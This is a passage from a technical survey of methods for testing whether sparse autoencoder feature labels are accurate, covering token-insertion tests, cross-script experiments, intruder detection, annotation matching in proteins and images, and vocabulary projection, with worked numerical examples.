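Ma and colleagues used edits of this kind in their token test of "reasoning features". They put three of a feature's strongest tokens at the start of a text without reasoning, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For each method, they divided the change in the feature's average activation by the standard deviation to get an effect size *d*.

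Their headline figure is that the tokens alone raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features. This counts effects as small as *d* = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from all the methods, which makes an effect easier to find. In the 14 settings in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the features had a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8). The label "reasoning" was therefore in serious doubt for many of the features, though the headline figure overstates how many.

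Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might represent a word that often accompanies reasoning, such as "wait", more readily than the reasoning itself. In a simplified case where the decoder directions are all perpendicular, the penalty on total activation shrinks every component of the activation vector by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose λ/2 is 1 and the word "wait" contributes a component of length 3 in a single direction. Suppose the reasoning also contributes a vector of length 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 directions because people can express the same argument in many ways. The SAE keeps a length of 2 for "wait" but drops all 100 parts of the reasoning, because each has a length of only 0.3. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues use this model to motivate their tests.

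### Coffee and coffins

Sometimes a feature activates on a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B whose labels came from OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", activates on the token "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". Suppressing the feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which supports the reading that the feature is tied to the letters. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, activates on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

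This mistake would be easy to miss in the top-activating examples. Coffee is presumably a much more common topic than coffins in the text used for labelling, so "references to coffee" would fit most of the examples. Changing "coffee" to "coffin" exposes the error because it keeps the first letters but changes the meaning.

The opposite edit keeps the meaning and changes the spelling. Ronge and colleagues did this with a different feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in an English passage and in German and Japanese translations of it. The Japanese result is hard to explain by spelling, so this feature's label is much better supported.

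Other edits showed that some features depend on a word or phrase regardless of its meaning. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activates on "exposure" in photography. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", does not activate on "coffee" alone but does activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

Labels were also poor at telling similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, covering topics such as cafés, drinks and cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured the activation of all five features on every list. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists.

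These are selected examples. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their paper doesn't show how often labels confuse spelling with meaning. They argue that a few failures this easy to find are a concern if people want to use features for safety. Some of the failures are problems with the label rather than the feature. The feature in layer 29 might be accurately labeled "the token 'coff'", though it would be a poor detector of conversations about coffee.

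### One language in two scripts

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin without losing any information, which changes the spelling of a sentence and nothing else. Sripad Karne of Columbia University used this conversion in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to test whether features and their labels depend on the written form.

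Karne took 300 English sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, along with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne mainly studied Gemma 3 27B and repeated the analysis on the 1B and 12B versions.

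The first part of the study compared which features were active at the last token of each text, without using labels. The measure was the Jaccard index:

J = (features active on both texts) / (features active on at least one of them)

If two texts each activate 22 features and share 12 of them, J is 12/32, or about 0.38. J averaged 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was paraphrased, and 0.50 when the language changed from Serbian to Russian. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern. Many features evidently respond to something close to meaning.

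The second part tested labels. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described content. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it wasn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
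|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features failed to activate on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrase. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Karne had chosen features that were already active on the original English sentence, so he treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

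The comparison between the two scripts is fairer, since neither was used in the selection. The features detected both scripts equally well in layer 16, but in layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap also grew with depth in the two smaller models. A language model had sorted the labels into those about content and those about form, but leaving out this step made little difference to the ratios.

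Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on written forms the model rarely saw in training. In a large public collection of web text, English makes up 40 to 45% of pages, Russian 6 to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian websites probably use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but four written forms are too few to establish it.

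Some misses involve a label that was incomplete before anyone tried Serbian, rather than a correct label that failed in a new script. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that the label fitted the feature's top-activating examples, at least partly, in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "policy and government" had been active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about spending money on flood-proof houses and crop diversification. Something else about the sentence may have activated it.

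The study also counts only features that are active at the last token. If a "mice" feature activated on the Serbian word for mice but stopped activating before the last token, it would count as a miss. The miss rates therefore don't measure how often a detector that reads every token would fail.

A "deception" alarm that passes tests in English may still fail in Serbian, and passing in one of Serbian's two scripts doesn't guarantee that it works in the other.

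### Finding the passage that does not belong

The methods so far require someone to put the pattern into words, but intruder detection first tests whether there is a pattern at all. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature, all with strengths from the same tenth of its range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. The judge can be a person or a language model, and neither needs a label for the feature.

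The two researchers acted as the human judges for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. They found passages with weak activations harder, but still did clearly better than chance. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

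Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and only 0.69 with the other's. These results suggest that a model can often stand in for a human judge on this task. But the people had developed the method themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, or 3 to 5 in the smaller comparison.

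The marks on the passages may also help the judge. In the four activating passages, they show which tokens activate the feature, while in the intruder they fall on random tokens. Paulo and Belrose roughly matched the number of marks, which should keep the judge from relying on counts, a problem Chen found in fuzzing, but the judge could still identify the intruder by marks in odd places.

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If features were on-off detectors of a single concept, the odd passage would be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest, but did no better than chance with four weak passages and one strong one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not simple on-off detectors of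 a single concept, which is another reason to sample passages from the whole range.

A high score shows that the passages belong together but doesn't identify what they share. The "coff" feature would probably pass easily, since four passages with "coff" marked look different from one without it, but the judge could still mislabel the feature as being about coffee.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found a similar problem in a model that predicts protein structure. They hoped to find features for biological functions and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Of 141 features, 17 passed, meaning that Claude found the intruder at least half the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than Claude overall (36.3% against 34.3%), and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude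 also passed with this rule. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid highlighted, so that the judge has to use the context. For the "coff" feature, a comparable test would use intruders about coffee that avoid the word, such as a passage about espresso.

A low score isn't conclusive either. For one feature, the judge found the intruder only 42% of the time, below the pass mark, but the feature's activations matched known zinc-binding sites. Scores also depend on the judge's settings. On features known to represent single amino acids, Claude scored 17% when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512.

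To learn what the 17 passing features had in common, Jedryszek and Crook had Claude write a description of each one in a separate step. Before calculating any results, they wrote down by hand which amino acid and which kind of annotated site each description implied. Every claim about the amino acid held up, as did 11 of the 16 claims about context that they could test.

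## Comparing activations with human annotations and written rules

Jedryszek and Crook still needed Claude to describe each feature before they could test the descriptions against annotated sites. Researchers can often do this kind of check without a language model. If people have already marked where a concept occurs, or a short program can mark it, the researcher only has to count how often the marks and the feature's activations coincide. This count tests the input claim, but only for concepts that someone has annotated or can define by a rule.

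### A rule for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, reserves a few ranges of numbers for Arabic script, so a program can recognise the script by checking each character's number.

The researchers turned this rule into a score for each token, which they call a proxy. For a string *s* that ends at the token, it is

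proxy = log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The proxy for a string *s* is log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ), where *P(s)* is the string's probability in the training data as a whole and *P(s | Arabic script)* is its probability in Arabic text. By Bayes' rule, this equals log( P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) ), which is easier to calculate. The program sets the numerator to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Using that as the denominator and taking natural logarithms, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string scores about −16.4, so the proxy is nearly binary.

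A feature's activation can depend on earlier tokens, so the program tries strings of several lengths that end at the same token and keeps the highest score. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens. For one of these tokens on its own, the researchers sampled places where it occurs and based the calculation on the share that were in Arabic script.

They then measured the feature's specificity, meaning how often the text is Arabic when the feature is active. Overall, 81% of active tokens were Arabic, but the share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Some of the apparent errors may come from the rule, which counts punctuation as non-Arabic because other scripts share it.

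Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the text is Arabic. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens. A correlation reflects both false alarms and misses, so it doesn't give the share of Arabic tokens the feature misses. Some of the misses followed a clear pattern. In a random sample, the feature missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When a character was split into two tokens, the feature activated only on the second, and a third feature activated on the first.

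Single neurons did much worse. The researchers checked the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron that best matched the feature's activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Sometimes the rule is less accurate than the feature. One rule, written for a feature that activates on DNA sequences, modelled DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. Because "CAT" is also an English word, the rule only scored groups of at least two tokens. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activations, but it missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the feature detected. Someone has to read the examples where the rule and the feature differ before deciding whether the label or the rule is wrong.

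Bricken and colleagues say they chose these features because they are easy to analyse. They would have struggled to write a rule for a feature such as "text concerning fantasy games". Their results show that a few features are labelled accurately, but not how many others would pass the same test.

### Counting the overlap

The same comparison gives an F1 score if the researcher counts tokens instead of calculating a correlation. The following numbers are constructed, apart from the 0.13% and 81% that they build on. Suppose a corpus of one million tokens contains 1,300 Arabic tokens, the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and 810 tokens are in both groups. Then

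precision = 810 / 1,000 = 0.81

recall = 810 / 1,300 ≈ 0.62

F1 = 2 × 810 / (1,000 + 1,300) ≈ 0.70

Researchers who use annotations usually treat the feature as a detector of the concept, whereas Huang and colleagues treated the label as a prediction of the feature's activity. This difference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

Plain accuracy would be useless here because a feature that never activated would be right on 99.87% of tokens. This feature is right on 99.93%, with errors on 190 tokens where it is active and 490 where it is inactive.

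### Protein features and a curated database

Biologists have spent decades annotating proteins. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand, lists binding sites, functional regions and other properties of individual proteins, often down to the single amino acid. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used these annotations to test SAE features from ESM-2, a language model that processes amino acids instead of words. Simon and Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters.

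They compared features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts across 50,000 proteins. For each pair of feature and concept, they tried five activation thresholds, compared the positions where the feature exceeded each threshold with the positions annotated with the concept, and kept the threshold with the highest F1.

Ordinary F1 caused a problem, because many annotations cover much more of a protein than any one feature does. One feature activates on exactly two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside these domains in the test set, so its precision was 1. But its recall was only 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore changed the definition of recall:

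precision = (active amino acids inside an annotated region) / (all active amino acids)

adjusted recall = (annotated regions with at least one active amino acid) / (all annotated regions)

The feature finds every domain, so its adjusted recall is 1 and so is its F1.

With this score, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15.

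To find out how much of this depended on what ESM-2 had learned, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of its weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new SAEs' features matched biological Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds matched single amino acids. Amino acids are the model's input, so even a shuffled network retains some information about them. A feature that matches "glycine" therefore provides little evidence of what the model learned, and less than one that matches a binding site.

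The number of matches also depends on the subject model. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same test on two sizes of ESM-2, with 20,480 features in each SAE. The 3-billion-parameter version had features for 233 of 476 concepts, while the 8-million-parameter version had them for 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. A concept may therefore have no matching feature because the subject model doesn't represent it well.

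Laboratory measurements can provide a further check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) looked at mutations that replace one amino acid with another. Mutations that silenced an annotation-matched feature at more positions caused the protein to lose more of its function in experiments. The researchers had not used these experiments to choose or label the features.

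### What the catalogue leaves out

Simon and Zou labelled less than 20% of the SAE features with Swiss-Prot concepts. The others may be meaningless, or they may respond to something that nobody has annotated, and the comparison can't distinguish these cases. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features they couldn't label from the database, so interpreting most of the dictionary still depended on a language model.

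Gaps in the annotations can also make a feature's correct activations look like false positives. One feature activates on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in many enzymes. Among the proteins that strongly activated it, only one had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for that protein in another database, InterPro, so the annotation was missing from Swiss-Prot. An open review on PREreview raised the question of whether an ordinary search for similar protein sequences would have filled the same gap. The answer affects how useful the feature is to biologists, but not whether its label is correct.

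The second database is essential to this argument, because without it researchers could dismiss any false alarm as a missing annotation.

A more common difficulty is that the program gives each feature the closest entry in the catalogue, even when no entry is right. Three of the InterPLM features received the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". A beta barrel is a tube-shaped protein structure, and these receptors are one family that has it. The first feature had an F1 of 0.998 and seems specific to the family. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also activate on other beta barrels. Both passed the threshold of 0.5, but "beta barrel" would be a better label for them. It therefore helps to check a label's precision and false alarms, and not only whether the feature passed.

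Adjusted recall does not detect the opposite error, where an annotation covers much more than the feature does. The feature that activates on only two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain gets a perfect score for the whole domain. "Two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases" describes the feature far better, but Swiss-Prot has no such annotation.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to get finer labels from the shape of the protein. They summarised the 21 amino acids around each position in 44 numbers, such as how sharply the protein's backbone curves and twists and how many other parts of the protein lie close by. A few of the numbers describe the mix of amino acids. They then trained a small classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

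Geometry could separate features that had the same database label. Four features in layer 4 shared the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On one protein, each activated on a different part of the domain, such as the middle of a bundle of helices or the links between two bundles. Geometry distinguished 78% of the features in that layer that shared a label, based on a comparison of which of the 44 numbers each classifier relies on.

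This method uses no language model, but it does rely on other models. Most of the shapes come from AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the argument partly circular. They repeated the analysis on a small set of experimentally determined structures. A person also still has to put the pattern in the 44 numbers into words to turn the classifier's output into a label.

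### Annotated images

Researchers compared neurons with annotations long before they had SAEs. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues combined several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, or labelled the whole image with a texture or a type of scene. The combined dataset, Broden, covered 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours that a program had assigned to pixels.

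They tested each unit of an image-recognition network in four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the annotated area for each concept.

The score is the intersection over union:

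IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

A unit counted as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This cutoff is low, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08, but the fixed activation threshold makes high scores impossible for large objects. If a concept covers 5% of the total area and the 0.5% where the unit is active lies entirely inside it, the IoU is still only 0.1.

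To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images, highlighted where the unit responded most strongly, and asked whether the label described most of them. For interpretable units in the last of five layers, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden had too few simple colours and textures to describe what the early units respond to, so the closest entry could be misleading. One unit was labelled "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

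They also rotated the 256 units of one layer into 256 random directions, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in the top examples of random directions as often as in those of neurons. The two studies used very different networks, but fixed annotations have the advantage that nobody can invent a new concept to suit the examples.

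### When two concepts occur together

Annotations can't separate concepts that nearly always appear in the same images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found an SAE feature that matched "sports ball" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes annotated with 80 object types. The four images that activated the feature most strongly were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis in general, but it could still score well on "sports ball" because tennis photographs usually contain one.

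To expose such errors, Klotz and colleagues edited images so that only one thing changed. In photographs of birds from CUB, a collection with 312 annotated attributes, they changed a single attribute, for example by replacing a plain breast with a spotted one. In COCO scenes, they removed one type of object. If a feature really represents the attribute, it should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Their score is

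TAPAScore = (average change when the attribute is added) − (average change when it is removed)

where a change is +1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 otherwise. If adding spots raises the share of images with an active feature by 40 percentage points and removing them lowers it by 30, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 (these numbers are invented). The COCO edits only remove objects, so there the first term is zero.

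The "matched features" can be a group, because an SAE may divide one concept among several features, such as one for horses with riders and another for horses in fields. The program first picks the feature that best fits the annotation, then the one that best fits the images still unexplained, up to a total of three. It treats the concept as present if any of them is active. These groups fitted the annotations better than single features did.

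But a better fit to the annotations didn't always mean a better response to the edits. With one type of SAE, the match to the bird attributes kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the fit of the feature groups was almost uncorrelated with the TAPAScore across SAEs. A high F1 alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to the labelled attribute and not to something that accompanies it.

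An image-generating model, Flux2, made the edits, so this part of the evaluation still depends on a model. People reviewed all 2,534 COCO pairs that the researchers kept. For the 2,933 bird pairs, people mainly reviewed those that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged edits are probably faulty.

The annotations contain errors too. For "striped breast", one of the images that most strongly activated the matched features showed a striped bird that the annotators had mislabeled. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images with the strongest activations showed birds that were orange underneath. Those features probably respond to orange plumage anywhere, which would make the label too narrow.

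### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Annotations can also supply labels for features of ordinary language models. People who post questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag them with topics such as "baseball". *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the tags from eleven forums to label SAE features of Gemma 2 9B.

For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and treated the feature as predicting a tag if the share exceeded some threshold. They tried 19 thresholds and kept the best. Their score is a modified F1:

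calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

*TP* is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, *FP* the number of untagged posts it picks out, and *FN* the number of tagged posts it misses. Ordinary F1, where *w* is 1, tends to be higher for common tags, which makes it hard to compare a common tag with a rare one. The weight corrects for this:

w = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀]

where π is the share of posts that have the tag and π₀ is a fixed reference share, which they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. Jørgensen and Hansen found that this heavy penalty improved the labels a great deal. They suggest that people often mention a topic in passing without tagging it. The penalty favours a higher threshold, which picks out only the posts that are mainly about the topic.

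They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with a low output score by Arad and colleagues' method, and kept the 50 best matches. Up to this point, people had written all the labels, and no language model had judged them.

They then tested whether the labels also described the features' effects on the model's output, using a steering benchmark called AxBench. The model has to follow an instruction while the researcher increases a feature's activation, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The original AxBench study had concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

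With tags as labels, steering did much better. On several forums it came close to the published result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, and it clearly outperformed 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked better overall, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers looked only at the rating for including the concept. The labels evidently often described the output correctly, even though the researchers had matched them mainly to the input. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

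Part of the improvement came from choosing better features rather than from the labels, because the features that the method selected steered better than random ones even when both sets had their Neuronpedia labels. The method did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well.

The steering result depends on ratings from a language model, GPT-4o mini, and some of those ratings look wrong. Raising a feature tagged "spain" made the steered model write a code example with a comment in Spanish, but the judge scored the output zero on including the concept. Raising a feature tagged "training" made the model fill a text drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth, and this also scored zero. The judge may have been too strict, but "muscle growth" may also be a better label for that feature than "training", a broad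 tag that people chose for sorting posts.

### Ruling out chance matches

Comparing every feature with every concept can produce many matches by luck. The Arabic test didn't have this problem because Bricken and colleagues had one label in mind. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features per layer with 433 concepts, or about 4.4 million pairs per layer. If an unrelated pair had one chance in a thousand of passing (an invented rate), about 4,400 of those pairs would pass by luck.

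Testing on held-out data removes most of these lucky pairs. Simon and Zou searched for matches in one half of their proteins and counted a match only if its F1 also exceeded 0.5 in the other half. At the invented rate, only about four of the 4,400 lucky pairs would pass again. This assumes the halves are independent, which may not be true if closely related proteins end up in both. Setlur and colleagues reduced this risk by grouping similar sequences and taking at most one protein from each group.

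Held-out data can't rule out a misleading match that has a systematic cause. The amino-acid features from the shuffled ESM-2 would pass the test on any set of proteins, and a tennis feature would match "sports ball" on new photographs too. Detecting such matches requires controls and edited inputs.

To measure how well an SAE matches annotations without having learned anything, Klotz and colleagues ran the same matching on an SAE with random weights and on random activations. Both fitted the annotations clearly worse than trained SAEs did, and their TAPAScores were close to zero. But the untrained SAE's matches improved steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because more features give more chances of a lucky fit. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained score before comparing SAEs of different sizes. Three measures of interpretability from earlier studies failed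 this check on at least one of the two collections, and one of them rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

A permutation test estimates the role of luck for each feature separately. Setlur and colleagues used one to decide whether geometry predicts a feature's activity better than chance:

1. Score how well the classifier predicts the positions where the feature is active.
2. Within each protein, move the active positions to random places, keeping their number the same.
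3. Score the same predictions against these shuffled positions.
4. Repeat the shuffling 100 times and see how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is usually one more than the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data, divided by 101. If two of the 100 shuffles do, it is 3/101, or about 0.03.

Testing 10,240 features at a limit of 0.05 would still let about 512 through by chance if geometry were irrelevant to all of them. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

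p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

Every feature up to that rank passes. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass to about 5%.

In layer 4, 93% of the features passed the permutation test for geometry, compared with 61% for InterPro annotations of individual positions. However, most of the geometric predictions were weak. The researchers scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01, because a typical feature is active on about 1% of positions. On 10,000 held-out proteins, 82% of the layer 4 features that had passed scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6. A feature that scores 0.1 does ten times better than chance and can easily pass the permutation test, but a label based on that geometry would still predict poorly where the feature activates.

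## Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection estimates a feature's effect on the output using only the weights of the subject model and the SAE, whereas annotations and rules test when the feature activates.

### From a direction to a list of tokens

The last step of a language model uses an output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model normalises its final activation vector and multiplies it by this matrix to get a score for each token, called a logit. A higher logit makes the token more probable. Vocabulary projection applies the same two steps to a feature's decoder direction *d*:

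w = W × norm(d)

Here *W* is the output matrix, *norm* is the model's final normalisation, and *w* contains one score per token. The researcher sorts the tokens by score and reads both ends of the list. The feature should promote the tokens at the top and suppress those at the bottom.

Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, its vocabulary has four tokens, and a feature's direction is (1, 7). Many current models normalise a vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which here is √((1² + 7²) / 2) = 5. The normalised direction is (0.2, 1.4), and the scores are:

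| Token | Row of the output matrix | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair | (1, 2) | 0.2 + 2.8 | 3.0 |
| comb | (−1, 2) | −0.2 + 2.8 | 2.6 |
| the | (1, 0) | 0.2 + 0 | 0.2 |
| tax | (2, −1) | 0.4 − 1.4 | −1.0 |

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this calculation in 2020 for whole activation vectors and called it the logit lens. In 2024, Bloom and Lin suggested using it on SAE features.

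The calculation uses no excerpts and no second language model, so anyone who repeats it gets the same list. Someone still has to name what the tokens have in common, which can be easy. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) shows a feature of Gemma 2 9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". Another feature's list has "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which share letters but not a meaning. Features that respond to something other than words, such as a position in the text, may have no helpful tokens.

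The list of projected tokens is evidence only for the claim about the feature's output, because the decoder direction doesn't show when the feature is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the projected tokens might expect it to activate on military history.

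### Labels from activating text and labels from tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating text with labels based on output tokens. They sampled 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Each feature got three labels:

- The first came from its top-activating examples. Most of these labels were already on Neuronpedia.
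- The second came from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection.
- The third came from a method called token change. The researchers ran 32 short random passages through the model, repeated the run with the feature held at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit. The label was based on the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

Token change costs more thought to set up than projection, but it includes the feature's effects through later layers.

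The test of a label against the feature's activations used ten sentences written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five that fitted the label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature was more active on average on the fitting sentences. If the feature was inactive on all ten, the label failed, so the pass rate can be far below 50%.

To test a label against the feature's effect on the output, the researchers raised the feature while the model continued three openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the labels, then saw the label and the three sets of text and had to pick the set that matched the label. A random guess would be right one time in three. Language models named the token lists, wrote the test sentences and judged the outputs, but the lists and the activations came only from the subject model and the SAE.

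Labels from activating text were better at predicting activations. For the Llama neurons, 85.6% of these labels passed the activation test, compared with 71.2% of the projection labels and 74% of the token-change labels. The order was reversed on the output test for features in Gemma's residual stream, where 56.5% of the projection labels passed, compared with 54.9% of the token-change labels and 49.2% of the labels from activating text.

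The advantage on the output test was less general than the one on the input test. The following table gives the percentages that passed the input and output tests, in that order, for three other groups. "MLP" marks SAEs trained on the blocks that contain the model's neurons. The margins of error are two to three percentage points.

| Features | Activating text | Projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
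| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 |

In all three groups, activating text did much better than projection on the input test. On the output test, projection was slightly worse in two groups and slightly better in the third, but none of these differences is clearly larger than the error. Someone who only wants to know what a feature does to the output therefore can't assume that projection will give the better label for every model.

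The label based on a feature's projected tokens often agrees with the label based on its activating text. The researchers compared the two labels for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the projected tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text did. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The researchers found no clear relation for the remaining 13%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

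Projection can also suggest inputs to try when no known text activates a feature. Up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma's SAEs had never activated on the text that Neuronpedia used. For each of 1,850 such features, the researchers ran about 1,600 prompts, either made from the feature's output tokens or written by Gemini to fit its label. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP blocks. In most of the successful cases, a single token at the start of a text was enough. Such a brief activation doesn't establish a label, but it gives the researcher an input to start from.

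### Checking whether the listed tokens appear

The output test above needs a judge. Arad and colleagues avoid this by measuring whether the tokens in a feature's projection become more probable when they raise the feature. They keep the top 20 tokens, add the feature at a high strength while the model reads "In my experience,", and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. The output score is

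S_out = P_after − P_before, with P = (1 − r / V) × p

where *r* is that token's rank, *p* its probability, and *V* the size of the vocabulary. If raising a feature moves "hair" from a negligible probability to first place with a probability of 0.8, its output score is about 0.8.

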